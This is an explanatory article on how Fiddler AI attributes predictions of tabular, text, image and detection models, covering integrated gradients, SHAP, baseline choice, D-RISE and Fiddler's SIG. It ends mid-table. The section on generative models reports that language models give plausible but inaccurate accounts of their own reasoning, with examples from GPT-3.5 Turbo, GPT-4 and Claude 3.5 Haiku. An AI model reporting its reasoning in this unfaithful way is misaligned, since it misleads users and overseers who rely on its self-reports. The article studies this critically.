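# How Fiddler AI explains text, image and deep learning models

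## Integrated gradients and what Fiddler needs to run it

Fiddler AI is a company in Palo Alto, California, that sells software for monitoring machine-learning models and explaining their predictions. Its founders had seen teams use models to make important decisions that the teams then could not explain, and Fiddler says this experience led to its first product, an explanation tool for large companies. It later added a tool for detecting changes in a model's live data. The company has since turned towards AI agents, and in January Fiddler (2026) announced $30 million of new funding for that work, bringing its total funding to $100 million.

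The explanation tool works best on tables. A credit model might take twenty columns as input, and the tool gives each column an attribution, a number for how much that column raised or lowered the prediction. One simple way to get this number is to reset the column to a typical value and measure how much the prediction changes. This works less well for images and text. An image of only 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 inputs, and resetting one of them usually changes the prediction very little because the neighboring pixels contain the same information. For text, a neural network first converts each word into an embedding, a list of often several hundred numbers, so a short paragraph also becomes thousands of inputs.

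Resetting features in groups gives a fairer account, and the Shapley value is the classic way to do it. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 for dividing the winnings of a cooperative game among the players. When the method is applied to a model, the features are the players. It changes them one at a time from absent to their actual values, records how far the prediction moves at each step, and averages each feature's share over all possible orders. The calculation needs the model's output for every subset of features. There are about a million subsets for twenty columns, and the number for 10,000 pixels is more than 3,000 digits long. SHAP is a family of methods that approximate Shapley values, usually by querying the model many times. SHAP typically represents an absent feature by filling in values from a reference dataset, which is a stored sample of normal data.

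### The formula and a worked example

Integrated gradients (IG) instead uses gradients of the model's prediction. A gradient is a list with one slope for each input number. Each slope is the rate at which the prediction changes when that number moves slightly and the others stay fixed. Neural networks learn by computing gradients, so the tools for computing them already exist, and one backward pass through the network gives the slopes for all 10,000 pixels.

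Slopes at the input itself can mislead, however. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, the paper that introduced IG, give a one-variable example: a function that climbs from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat from there on. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so a method that looks only there gives x no credit, although x caused the whole rise. Networks flatten out in just this way once they are confident of an answer. The remedy in IG is to collect slopes along the whole way from a neutral starting point, the baseline input, to the actual input:

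IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ] dα

Here F is the model's output, such as the probability of one class, x is the actual input, x′ is the baseline input, and the subscript i picks out one input number. As α goes from 0 to 1, the point x′ + α(x − x′) moves in a straight line from the baseline to the actual input, and ∂F/∂xᵢ is the slope for input i at each point on that line. The integral is the average slope along the path, and the factor in front is the change in input i from the baseline to the actual input. In the flat example, the slope is 1 for half the path and 0 for the rest, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying that by the change of 2 gives x an attribution of 1, which is the full rise in the output.

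Take f = x₁² × x₂ with input (2, 3) and baseline input (0, 0). The function goes from 0 to 12. On the path, x₁ = 2α and x₂ = 3α. The slope for x₁ is 2x₁x₂ = 12α², which averages 4, and multiplying by the distance 2 gives an attribution of 8. The slope for x₂ is x₁² = 4α², which averages 4/3, and multiplying by the distance 3 gives 4. The two attributions add up to 12. IG attributions always add up to the prediction minus the prediction for the baseline input, a property called completeness. Multiplying the slopes at the input by the input values would have given 24 and 12, which add up to 36, three times the actual change.

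Shapley values for the same function are 6 and 6, which also sum to 12. Switching on x₁ first doesn't change the output, because x₂ is still zero, so x₂ gets all 12 when it is switched on. In the other order x₁ gets all 12, and the Shapley values average the two orders. IG increases both variables together and gives x₁ more because it is squared. Sundararajan and colleagues give a starker example, a function that returns the smaller of two numbers. With input (1, 3) and baseline (0, 0), IG attributes the whole output to the first number, while Shapley values attribute half to each. They call the preference for either answer somewhat subjective, and that seems right. IG and SHAP can disagree about a prediction without a mistake in either calculation.

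When Fiddler announced a collaboration with Captum, Facebook AI's explanation library for PyTorch, it presented IG as the provably unique method under a set of desirable axioms. Later work found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) recounts this work and repairs the claim with four new sets of axioms, each of which singles out IG among a class of attribution methods. One set combines completeness with linearity (the attributions for a weighted sum of two models are the weighted sum of their attributions), zero credit for inputs that the model ignores, and a condition on symmetric inputs. These results take the baseline input as given, so the user still has to choose one.

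### Fifty steps and a sum

Software cannot compute the integral exactly for a real network, so it averages the gradient at a limited number of points along the path. Sundararajan and colleagues divide the path into equal steps and take the gradient at the far end of each. With 50 steps, the example above yields about 8.24 and 4.12 instead of 8 and 4. The sum is 12.36 instead of 12, which is 3% too high.

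Users can run this check without knowing the true attributions, by adding up the computed attributions and comparing the total with the difference between the two predictions. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend this check, and taking more steps if the total is off. They found that 20 to 300 steps were enough to come within 5%, though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000 because its output was strongly nonlinear. On the toy function, the total is off by 7.6% with 20 steps and by 0.5% with 300.

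The position of the points matters as much as the number of steps. In the example, placing the 50 points in the middle of their steps instead of at the far end would cut the error to about 0.01%. Seldon's tutorial *Integrated gradients for MNIST*, which explains a classifier of handwritten digits, also uses 50 points but spaces them by the Gauss-Legendre rule, which is exact for a function as simple as the one in the example. A correct total is still weak evidence that each attribution is correct, since errors of opposite sign can cancel.

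### Choosing the baseline input

Passing the completeness check doesn't show that the baseline input is a good one. If the baseline input in the example is changed from (0, 0) to (2, 0), the function is still zero there, so there are still 12 units to distribute. But x₁ no longer changes along the path, so IG assigns it 0 and assigns all 12 to x₂. Both this attribution and the original one satisfy the check exactly.

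Images show the same effect with the usual black baseline input. A black pixel is zero in both the image and the baseline input, so the factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) is zero and the pixel gets no attribution, however much the network depends on it. If a network recognizes a tire by its blackness, IG will give no attribution to the blackest part of the tire. Using more steps does not help, and a gray baseline input causes the same problem for gray pixels instead.

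Sundararajan and colleagues say a baseline input should carry no signal and should get a score near zero from the model, so that the attributions account for nearly the whole prediction. A low score alone is not enough, because someone could imperceptibly alter a picture of a microscope until the network's score for "elephant" fell to zero, and the attributions would then partly reflect the altered picture. For object recognition, a black image and an image of random noise both meet the two conditions, though black tends to give cleaner pictures of edges. For text, they use all-zero embeddings. No real sentence corresponds to that input, but training tends to leave unimportant words with small embeddings, so zero can reasonably represent a complete lack of importance. Fiddler's *Integrated Gradients vs SHAP* suggests the embedding of an empty text, or of a sentence made up of the "no word"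 tokens that some models use as padding.

Fiddler often calls the reference dataset a "baseline dataset", which can confuse newcomers. SHAP usually compares a prediction with the average prediction over that dataset, whereas IG compares it with the prediction for one baseline input. The two methods may therefore divide up different totals, and they also use different rules to divide them.

### When to use IG and when SHAP

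Fiddler recommends IG when the model is piecewise differentiable and its gradient is available, and a Shapley method otherwise. That means IG for neural networks and logistic regression, and a Shapley method for decision trees, including random forests and boosted trees. A tree's output is flat almost everywhere, with sudden jumps, so its gradients are zero and IG would attribute nothing to any input. Tree SHAP is a fast version of SHAP that exploits the tree's structure. IG needs a continuous path between inputs, and words are discrete, so for text the path can run through the embeddings instead. The software then adds up the attributions within each word's embedding.

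Fiddler's main stated reason is speed. IG typically needs gradients at about 50 points, whereas a Shapley method has to sample from exponentially many combinations of features. Ankur Taly, a co-author of the IG paper, worked at Fiddler and co-wrote this advice, as the post discloses. He and Luke Merrick also wrote the paper behind Fiddler's own version of SHAP, a competing Shapley method. Taly's involvement doesn't affect the point about trees, but the claim about speed needs a closer look.

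Fiddler's documentation lists the complexity of IG as O(N) and that of Shapley methods as O(2ⁿ), meaning that the work for IG grows in proportion to the number of inputs, while the work for Shapley methods doubles with each added input. This compares approximate IG with exact Shapley values, which hardly anyone computes for a large model. According to the same page, SHAP samples subsets of features. Release notes for the Fiddler Python client also list two adjustable settings for Fiddler SHAP, n_permutation and n_background, which only make sense for a method that limits how much it computes.

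Counting calls to the model gives a fairer comparison. Sundararajan and colleagues note that one randomly chosen order of the features takes about one call per feature. Fifty orders therefore take 1,000 calls for a table of twenty columns and 500,000 for the small image. IG needs 50 gradients in either case. Each gradient takes a few times as much computation as a plain prediction, and more for a bigger network, but IG still needs a few thousand times less computation for the image. The gap is modest for the table. Grouping the pixels into patches would narrow it for images too, but the attributions would be coarser. So the advice holds for images and long texts, but the exponential in the documentation greatly overstates the gap.

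Another advantage of IG, which Fiddler emphasizes less, is that the sum of the attributions usually reveals when too few steps were used. *Integrated Gradients vs SHAP* reports no known systematic study of how well kernel SHAP, the general-purpose version, approximates true Shapley values, and checking the sum doesn't show how close the approximation is. In the toy example, sampling a single order gives attributions of 0 and 12, which add up to the correct total even though each is off by 6.

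### The methods on offer and the files they need

As of 2026, Fiddler documents the following methods.

| Method | What it does | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | Samples subsets of features | Predictions only |
| Fiddler SHAP | Compares the input with many reference rows and can give confidence intervals | Predictions only |
| Tree SHAP | Uses the structure of a tree model to save work | A tree model; off by default |
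| Permutation | Swaps in random values for a feature and averages the change | Predictions only |
| Zero-reset, mean-reset | Sets a feature to zero, or to its mean in the reference dataset | Continuous features |
| Integrated gradients | Averages slopes along a path | A differentiable model and its gradient |
| Fiddler's SIG | Combines IG with another method for computer vision | A vision model |
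| Custom explainer | Runs the user's own method | Code from the user |

According to Fiddler's *ExplainMethod* reference page, the Python client has built-in names for only six of these methods, which don't include Tree SHAP or SIG. The page recommends Fiddler SHAP for most purposes and IG for neural networks, including image and text models with embeddings. It also defines permutation differently from the table, as the loss of overall accuracy when a column is shuffled. This definition applies to the whole model and the table's to a single prediction, so a user should check which number Fiddler is showing before relying on it.

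All of these methods have to run the model, so the user must upload it to Fiddler. Fiddler's *Model Artifact and Model Package* describes the upload as a directory containing the saved model file and a Python script named package.py. The script must define a function, get_model, that returns a model object with a predict function, which takes a table of inputs and returns a table of predictions. Because Fiddler runs the model through this script, the model can be built in any framework. The directory can also include saved preprocessing steps, such as an encoder that turns categories into numbers, and a list of the software libraries the model needs. Fiddler's *Uploading Model Artifacts* shows how to upload the directory with a single command, add_artifact.

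SHAP needs only the model's predictions. The example script in Fiddler's *TensorFlow SavedModel* guide is about twenty lines long. It loads a network and returns its predictions, and contains no gradient code. For IG, the user must also make the prediction's gradient available to Fiddler. An early release of the client added helper code to do this for models in Keras, TensorFlow's high-level interface. Users can add their own explanation method by writing an explain_custom function in package.py, and can make it the default through Fiddler's *XaiParams* settings.

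Some companies cannot or will not upload a model. Fiddler can still monitor for drift, a change in live data relative to the reference dataset. For explanations, it can train a surrogate, or stand-in model, but only for tabular data, not for text or images. The surrogate is a set of boosted decision trees fitted with standard settings to the true outcomes rather than to the original model's predictions. Its attributions therefore describe a different model of the same data, which may be right where the original is wrong. Fiddler's *Explainability* guide calls such explanations approximate and reserves "high-fidelity" for those from the real model.

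### Running IG in production

An engineering post by Uber describes the work needed to make gradients available when the company built IG into Michelangelo, its in-house machine-learning platform. Uber's pipelines packaged models in formats designed for fast, portable predictions, which did not preserve the ability to compute gradients. The engineers changed the pipelines to save the raw TensorFlow and PyTorch models as well, along with the choice of baseline input. They also wrote a wrapper, similar in purpose to package.py, that converts inputs and selects which output to explain. Because categories such as payment method have no gradients, they extended IG to start from the embeddings inside the network. They also added checks for categories that first appear after training, which would otherwise crash the calculation.

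Uber reports that one team used IG to discover that a feature of no importance in training had come to dominate a model's live predictions, and fixed the data pipeline responsible. Uber also reports that disturbing the features IG ranked highest reduced the models' performance more than disturbing the top-ranked features from SHAP or two other methods. Uber gives no figures for this, and Sundararajan and colleagues had warned about this kind of test because a disturbed input may look like nothing in the training data, and the model may perform worse for that reason alone.

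Explanations still took a lot of computation, even with a method that needs only tens of gradients. Each one requires many forward and backward passes, so Uber had to spread the work over many processors, which cut the running time by more than 80% in some cases. Users also still needed to know their networks well to pick a baseline input and the right layer. The system explains predictions in batches after they are made, and Uber was still exploring how to deliver an explanation alongside a live prediction.

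## Explaining a prediction made from text or mixed inputs

To explain a prediction made from text, the software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model then uses a lookup table to find an embedding for each token. The user also needs a baseline input of the same length. Captum's *IMDB TorchText Interpret*, a tutorial on a film-review classifier, creates one by repeating the "no word" padding token. The Alan Turing Institute's *Feature Attribution with Integrated Gradients in NLP* lists neutral text as another common choice.

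### From embeddings to a number for each word

IG produces one attribution for every number in an embedding, and Fiddler keeps their signs when it adds them up for each word.

Suppose a classifier gives the comment "silly man" a toxicity score of 0.55 and two padding tokens a score of 0.05. Each embedding in this invented example has only three numbers, to keep the arithmetic short.

| Word | Attributions within the embedding | Sum with signs | Sum ignoring signs |
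|---|---|---|---|
| silly | +0.50, −0.10, +0.05 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| man | +0.30, −0.28, +0.03 | 0.05 | 0.61 |

The sums with signs add up to 0.50, the difference between the two scores. The sums without signs add up to 1.26 and make the two words look almost equally important. Keeping the signs is therefore right if the user wants each word's net effect. But a total as small as 0.05 doesn't by itself show whether the model hardly uses the word or, as here, large effects in opposite directions have canceled out.

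The path between the two inputs can also be criticized. The point halfway between a padding token and "silly" is a list of numbers that does not correspond to any word. *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, which proposes a variant of IG, argues that such points do not represent real text, so the gradients IG collects there are questionable. The completeness check cannot detect this problem, because the attributions add up correctly whether or not the points along the path resemble text.

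SHAP avoids these points by removing whole words. If a model has no mask token (a token that stands for a hidden word), Fiddler's documentation suggests replacing the word with a zero value. SHAP gives one attribution per word, so there are no attributions to sum within an embedding, but opposite effects can still cancel. Suppose a sentiment model scores an empty text 0.5, "not" 0.4, "bad" 0.1 and "not bad" 0.7. Adding "bad" to the empty text lowers the score by 0.4, while adding it to "not" raises the score by 0.3. The Shapley value for "bad" is the average of these two changes, −0.05.

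SHAP also takes little compute for very short texts. A five-word sentence has 32 subsets of words, so exact Shapley values require only 32 predictions, fewer than the 50 gradients IG typically needs. A 30-word comment has about a billion subsets, too many to evaluate one by one.

In Fiddler, SHAP and Fiddler SHAP show how each word affects the prediction. For Integrated Gradients (IG), users can set the tokenization in package.py. They can also edit the text on screen and immediately see the new prediction and its explanation.

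### Testing a toxicity classifier

Fiddler and the Captum team published an example that depends on this kind of editing. They further trained BERT, a language model from Google, to recognize toxic comments. Their data were 160,000 labeled comments from the discussion pages of English Wikipedia, split into about 60% for training, 20% for development and 20% for testing. The model reached 97% accuracy on the training comments and 96% on the test comments.

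The 96% accuracy is hard to judge because the post doesn't give the share of toxic comments. If one comment in ten were toxic, a model that called everything harmless would be 90% accurate. The test set has about 32,000 comments, so 96% accuracy means about 1,280 mistakes. If every mistake were a missed toxic comment, the model would miss 40% of the toxic comments in a set that was one-tenth toxic, or 8% in a set that was half toxic.

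The team then ran IG on a sentence that was not in the data, "that man is so silly". "Silly" got the highest attribution, as they thought it should, but "man" also got a positive one. They thought the model might treat "man" as a toxic word, or the word might matter only because it was the subject of the sentence. When they changed "man" to "boy", "boy" got an even higher attribution. They concluded that the model probably treats both words as toxic, and "boy" more so.

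The swap supports only part of that conclusion. "Boy" has the same role in the sentence as "man", so the difference between their attributions must come from the words themselves. But most of each attribution could still come from the role. Putting a more neutral word such as "person" in the same place would help separate the effect of the word from the effect of its role. Comparing the toxicity scores of the edited sentences would also help, since the change in score measures the effect of a swap directly and doesn't depend on a baseline input.

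The team then ran a rough database query to look for a cause in the data. About a third of the texts containing "boy" were toxic, compared with almost a seventh of those containing "man", which matches the order of the attributions. The team warned that this was not hard proof of why the model behaved as it did, and that "boy" might not always get a higher attribution than "man". They left a fuller analysis for a later post.

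These figures are also hard to interpret without the overall share of toxic comments, which is missing. If a tenth of all comments were toxic, those containing "man" would be only slightly more likely than average to be toxic, and the data would only weakly link the word to toxicity. "Boy" may also tend to appear alongside insults. One way to test the team's explanation would be to retrain the model on data in which "boy" is no more common in toxic comments than in harmless ones, and see whether the word's attribution falls.

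The procedure is still worth copying. An attribution suggests what the model may be relying on, an edit tests this, and the training data may show where the model learned it. The edit is the strongest evidence of the three because it shows what the model does with another real sentence. One edited sentence can't show whether the model generally scores "boy" higher, but making the same swap in several hundred comments would.

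### Models that mix text, tables and event records

A lender's model might combine an applicant's income and debts with a written statement and a list of past transactions. Fiddler announced a preview of All-Purpose Explainable AI, which is meant for such models, on April 27, 2021, according to its list of product announcements. In *Introducing All-Purpose Explainable AI*, Fiddler promised explanations of deep learning models with mixed inputs "at any granularity, recursive to any level", calculated with IG. A new markup format would let customers decide how finely to divide an explanation and add their own explanation methods. In the demonstration, which used a lending model, users could see the overall effect of each input, look more closely at the text, and change any input on the same screen.

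Completeness makes the levels possible and keeps the grand total of the attributions the same at every level. Attributions within an embedding can be summed to give a total for the token, token totals to give one for the sentence, and sentence totals to give one for the whole statement. In the same way, attributions for the fields of a transaction can be summed to give a total for the transaction, and transaction totals to give one for the account history.

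Which inputs seem important to a user can still depend on the level of the explanation. In another invented example, a model scores an applicant 0.70 and the baseline input 0.40. Income contributes +0.20, debt −0.10, the account history +0.15 and the written statement +0.05, so the statement looks like the least important input. One level down, however, the phrases "steady job" and "missed payments" in the statement contribute +0.25 and −0.20, making them two of the strongest influences on the score.

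How the input is divided also affects percentages. In its display for tabular models, Fiddler shows each attribution as a percentage of the sum of the absolute values of all attributions. By that rule, income in the example accounts for 40% when the statement counts as one input but 22% when the two phrases count separately, even though the model and the applicant are the same. Percentages are therefore comparable only between explanations that divide the input in the same way.

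The baseline input is harder to choose for mixed data. Padding can stand for a missing statement and an empty list for a missing history, but an income of zero has a specific meaning on a credit application, so an average income is a more neutral choice. The explanation then shows two kinds of comparison side by side. The attribution for income is relative to a typical applicant, and the attribution for the statement is relative to having written nothing.

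Fiddler called the preview an industry first, but the announcement includes no evaluation of whether the explanations were accurate, how long they took or whether they helped anyone find a fault in a model. Fiddler's current explainability guide doesn't use the product's name, but it says that IG extends naturally to models with mixed inputs and can compute attributions for layers inside a network.

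### Generative language models

A classifier outputs a single score, but a generative language model writes its answer one token at a time, and each token is a separate prediction. Explaining a 200-token answer with IG at 50 points per token would take 10,000 gradients. The user would get 200 sets of attributions and would still have to work out from them why the whole answer was wrong.

Joshua Rubin, then Fiddler's director of data science, gave further reasons to doubt that IG and Shapley values suit large language models (LLMs) in a November 2023 talk, *Can LLMs Be Explained?* He pointed out that the models are enormous and often proprietary, and that they have dozens of attention layers, the parts of the network that relate tokens to one another. He also argued that users can get an LLM to do new tasks just by describing them, an ability that would be hard to predict from the arithmetic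 inside the model. Rubin compared explaining an LLM at the level of that arithmetic to diagnosing a stomachache from the patient's atoms, because methods that work at that level might miss the reasoning that matters.

Some of these reasons are stronger than others. Secrecy rules out IG, which needs gradients, but not SHAP, which needs only outputs. A company that runs its own model also has access to the gradients. A model's size means the calculation takes a lot of computing power, but doesn't make it wrong. The argument about reasoning is more serious, though Rubin put it cautiously and thought the older methods would still be useful in some cases.

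Rubin had already tried asking a model what it was doing. *What is ChatGPT Thinking?* (Rubin, 2023) describes a game of 20 questions with GPT-3.5 Turbo, one of the models behind ChatGPT. He asked it to think of an object. According to its replies, the object had moving parts, some versions used electricity, and people could use it for calculations. When he guessed a computer, the model confirmed it. Rubin had set the model to pick the most likely token almost always, so the same conversation always produced the same replies. He then replayed the game and guessed "computer" earlier, and each time the reply was no. In three more conversations, he asked for the answer, then went back and guessed that object, and the reply was no every time.

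The model had evidently not chosen an object before the last question. Rubin concluded that when a user asks an LLM to explain an answer, it generates a plausible account of why it would have given that answer, without examining how it actually produced it. In the talk he also described a Microsoft Research test in which GPT-4 translated "the doctor is here" into Portuguese with the masculine form. Its explanation was that this was the default for that profession, and it listed teachers among the professions for which it would use the feminine. In a new session, however, it used the masculine for the teacher too.

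Rubin suggested two practical substitutes. One is to reword a question and see whether the answer changes. Fiddler Auditor, an open-source tool the company introduced in May 2023, uses another model to reword the question, then measures how similar the answers are. The idea is that answers based on solid knowledge should stay stable while invented ones vary. This can reveal an unreliable answer, but a model that has learned something false may repeat it consistently. Two sentences that differ only by the word "not" can also get a high similarity score.

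The other substitute is for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software finds documents relevant to a question and adds them to the prompt. Rubin's team varied the documents, generated the answer again and looked for the variants that changed it most. This is attribution with documents as the features, and it needs no access to the model's internals. With five documents, 32 runs cover every combination. Removing one document at a time takes fewer runs but can mislead. If two documents contain the same fact, removing either one may not change the answer, just as removing a single pixel may not change a prediction for an image.

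Rubin was impressed by research that tries to interpret a model's internal workings, but he didn't think it was practical yet. In 2023 OpenAI had used GPT-4 to describe what individual neurons in a smaller model responded to, and Anthropic had separated overlapping concepts in a very simple model. He said both teams had conceded that the work would be hard to repeat on full-size models.

That assessment is out of date. *Josh Batson on Understanding How and Why AI Works* (Frazier, Batson and Patja, 2025) discusses later work by Anthropic, where Batson is a researcher, on its commercial models. In one experiment, a Claude model had to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The researchers found the concept "rabbit" active inside the model before it began the second line. When they suppressed that concept, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". So a model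 can plan ahead even though it writes one token at a time. Rubin's game shows only that GPT-3.5 Turbo had no fixed plan in that setting.

Another experiment supports his distrust of self-explanations. Claude 3.5 Haiku added two numbers by working out the last digit and the rough size of the sum in parallel, but when asked how it did this, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. The prompts in this research were about 100 tokens long, while a single retrieved document can be many times longer.

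### What Fiddler offers for generative models in 2026

Fiddler now concentrates on scoring what generative models write. It uses its Centor Models, which are language models trained for this work and were renamed from Trust Models in May (*Product Releases*, 2026). They check text for unsafe content, personal information and claims that the source documents don't support. The safety model returns a yes-or-no flag and a probability for each of 11 dimensions. If an input is unlike the data a Centor Model was trained on, Fiddler can pass it to a general-purpose model for a second check. According to Fiddler's own marketing, the models return results in under 80 milliseconds and cost up to 98% less than external LLMs.

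In February 2026, Fiddler introduced three scores for RAG systems, one new and two revised from older versions. Its documentation says that all three come from general LLMs acting as judges, not from Centor Models. One score rates how well the answer addresses the question, another rates how relevant the retrieved documents are, and a yes-or-no score records whether the documents support the answer. Together they help locate a fault, since irrelevant documents point to the search step, while an on-topic but unsupported answer suggests that the model invented something or that the search found too little.

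The judges also write reasons for their scores. The February release notes describe these reasons as more detailed and better aligned with the scores. Rubin's warning also applies to them, because a reason can fit a score perfectly without describing how the judge arrived at it.

These scores can show that an answer is unsupported, but they aren't attributions, so they can't show which part of the prompt led the model to write it. The release notes for January to May 2026 list many new evaluators and ways to inspect an agent's activity, but no attribution method for generative models.

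The cybersecurity company CrowdStrike has agreed to buy Fiddler and plans to sell its software as Falcon Observe. *CrowdStrike moves to acquire Fiddler and Dreadnode, adding AI observability and testing* (Otto, 2026) cites a reported price of $400 million. The deal was still pending in mid-November, according to EconoTimes' *AMD Announces Fiddler AI Collaboration to Monitor Agent Activity* (2026). CrowdStrike (2026) promises that customers will be able to see what an agent did and "understand why it acted".

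A user can partly answer that question from Fiddler's records of an agent's activity, which show the documents the agent retrieved, the models it called and the actions it took. For example, the user might find that the agent opened an outdated policy before giving a wrong answer. To find out whether the policy caused the mistake, the user would still have to replace the document and run the agent again, much as Rubin's team did with their chatbot.

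## Explaining image classification and object detection

An image classifier gives the whole image one score per class. IG can divide any of those scores among the pixels, and the software displays the attributions as a heatmap, in which color shows each pixel's attribution. In a video demonstration, *Image Explainability for Computer Vision Models*, Fiddler applies IG to a model that sorts sonar images of the seafloor into planes, ships and empty seabed.

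### The sonar example

The model classified one image as a ship. Much of the attribution fell on the acoustic shadow, the dark patch behind an object where no sound reaches the seabed. The presenter joked that the shadow looked a bit like a ship if you squinted. He said the model has trouble with uneven ground because rocks and cracks distort the shadows.

A developer can conclude from the heatmap alone that the shadow raised the ship score for this image, relative to the baseline input. That isn't necessarily a fault, because a shadow has the outline of the object that casts it and so may be good evidence on flat ground. The separate claim that the model has trouble on rocky ground needs error rates to support it, and Fiddler gives none.

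To test the first conclusion, the developer could cover the shadow with seabed texture copied from nearby and leave the object alone, then restore the shadow and cover the object instead. If the model relies mainly on the shadow, the ship score should fall much further after the first edit. Texture is better than a flat color because a blank patch would be unlike anything in the training data. Repeating the edits on a few hundred images would show whether the model generally relies on shadows, and comparing error rates on flat and rocky seabed would show whether this hurts its accuracy.

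The choice of baseline input also matters, because sonar shadows are nearly black and a black baseline would hide them, just as it hides the black of a tire. A developer who repeated the analysis with a black baseline could wrongly conclude that the model ignores the shadow.

### Why each box needs its own explanation

An object detector draws boxes around the objects in an image. Each box comes with four coordinates, a probability for every class and often an "objectness" score, the probability that the box contains any object. The detector gives no single score for the whole image, so the user has to choose which box to explain.

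Methods designed for classifiers can fail to explain each of a detector's boxes separately. Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps*, tried Grad-CAM, which builds a coarse heatmap from a network's internal layers, on the detector YOLOv3. The heatmap for one person also highlighted other objects of similar categories. In *Towards Trust of Explainable AI in Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* (2023), a detector drew two boxes on a scan with only one nodule. A doctor would want to know what caused the false box, but all but one of the methods explained both boxes at once. The exception was D-RISE, which Petsiuk and colleagues had designed for detectors.

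IG can also explain a single box if the software applies it to one network output at a time. *DExT* (Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues, 2022) produces one heatmap for the class and one for each coordinate, since the pixels that identify a cat may differ from those that determine the left edge of its box. With five heatmaps per box and 50 gradients per heatmap, an image with ten boxes requires 2,500 gradients.

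### How D-RISE works

D-RISE needs no gradients. It hides parts of the image at random and records which parts have to stay visible for the detection to survive:

1. Generate several thousand random masks, each hiding about half the image in soft-edged patches.
2. Run the detector on every masked copy of the image.
3. In each output, find the box most similar to the one being explained. The similarity is the overlap of the two boxes (shared area divided by combined area), times the similarity of their class probabilities, times the objectness score if the detector has one.
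4. Use that similarity as the mask's weight and add up the weighted masks.

Suppose the box contains a tennis racket. One mask leaves the racket and the player's arms visible, and the closest box has an overlap of 0.9, a class similarity of 0.9 and an objectness of 0.8. The mask's weight is the product of these three numbers, about 0.65. Another mask hides the arms, and the numbers drop to 0.8, 0.5 and 0.5, for a weight of 0.20. Over thousands of masks, the arms get a high total because they tend to be visible when the weight is large.

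D-RISE uses the same masked runs for every box in the image, but it needs many of them. With 5,000 masks on a data-center GPU, Petsiuk and colleagues needed about 70 seconds per image for YOLOv3 and 170 seconds for another detector, Faster R-CNN. D-RISE can also explain a box that the detector never drew. In one image the detector missed a backpack, and the heatmap for the missing box highlighted the straps, which suggests that the network had picked up part of the evidence.

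The researchers also planted a fault to see whether D-RISE would reveal it. They put a blue dot at the corner of every fire hydrant's bounding box and trained YOLOv3 on the altered images. The detector then mistook a patch of background near a dot for a hydrant, and the heatmap highlighted the dot. This is stronger evidence than a heatmap that merely looks sensible, because the researchers knew what the heatmap should highlight.

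### What Fiddler discloses about SIG

Fiddler's own method for object detectors is SIG, which the demonstration expands as "Segmentation Integrated Gradients" and Fiddler's documentation as "Super Integrated Gradients". The documentation describes it as a combination of IG and D-RISE. Fiddler calls the method proprietary and doesn't explain how it combines the two. The word "segmentation" suggests that SIG may assign attributions to whole regions, but that is a guess. Fiddler also doesn't specify the baseline input or whether the attributions add up to a known total, so users can't run the completeness check.

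In the Fiddler demonstration, a detector finds a racket on a tennis court, and SIG gives strong attributions to the player's arms as well as the racket. For skis, it highlights the poles. In a kitchen scene, some of the strongest attributions for the sink fall on the faucet, outside the sink's bounding box. The presenter says the detector is more confident about a knife when other knives are nearby. A user could check this by covering the other knives and seeing whether the confidence falls.

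Petsiuk and colleagues had already used D-RISE to find the ski poles and the faucet. They traced the faucet result to the training data, where the faucet usually sits just above the sink but outside its labeled box. The agreement makes SIG's heatmaps more believable, but it isn't independent confirmation, because SIG builds on D-RISE and Fiddler picked the examples.

The kitchen explanation took six seconds on a CPU, and the presenter said about ten was typical. How much faster this is than D-RISE depends partly on how many masks D-RISE uses. MathWorks' *Explainability in Object Detection for MATLAB, TensorFlow, and PyTorch Models* uses only 512 in one example. At the speed reported in 2020, 512 masks would take about seven seconds for YOLOv3 on a GPU, though the heatmap would be noisier than with more masks. Fiddler doesn't name the detector in its demonstration, so the size of SIG's advantage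 is unknown.

The presenter said that Fiddler was looking forward to writing a paper on SIG, but none seems to have appeared under either name. Other methods with the same abbreviation could be mistaken for Fiddler's. In Padmanabhan and colleagues' toolkit, SIG means IG averaged over noisy copies of an image, and in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) it means another variant of IG. Other researchers have published methods with similar ingredients to Fiddler's. In *SABSE*, for example, Henkel, Keilbach and colleagues (2026) divide the image into meaningful segments and estimate a Shapley value for each. Outsiders can examine that design, which they can't do with Fiddler's SIG.

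It is also unclear how a customer would get a SIG heatmap today. In July 2026, Fiddler's documentation described on-screen explanations only for tables and text, and referred users to the Python client for everything else. That client has no built-in name for SIG. The image tutorial, Fiddler's *CV Inputs*, covers only drift. Fiddler may have dropped the screens shown in the video, or kept them without documenting them. A buyer who needs image explanations should ask Fiddler to demonstrate them on the buyer's own detector. If that isn't possible, the buyer might be able to run D-RISE through the custom explainer option.

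### How color scaling changes a heatmap

Even correct attributions can mislead when they are displayed as colors. Fiddler's *Making Image Explanations Human-Centric* (2023) examines this problem using Microsoft's Swin Transformer, an image classifier, and one 224-by-224-pixel image of an eagle and a magpie. The trained model gave "eagle" a probability above 90% and "magpie" less than 1%. Fiddler ran IG for both birds on this model and on two untrained copies with random weights, using a gray image as the baseline. In the resulting explanations, blue marks pixels that raised the score, red marks pixels that lowered it, and white marks pixels that had no effect.

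Fiddler then scaled the colors in two ways. Separate scaling stretches each heatmap between its own lowest and highest attribution. Joint scaling uses the lowest and highest attributions across both heatmaps. An invented example with three patches shows how much the results can differ, with scaled values from 0 (the lowest color) to 1 (the highest).

| Patch | Strong map | Weak map | Both maps, scaled separately | Weak map, scaled jointly |
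|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.40 | +0.0004 | 1.00 | 0.2008 |
| B | −0.10 | −0.0001 | 0.00 | 0.1998 |
| C | +0.20 | +0.0002 | 0.60 | 0.2004 |

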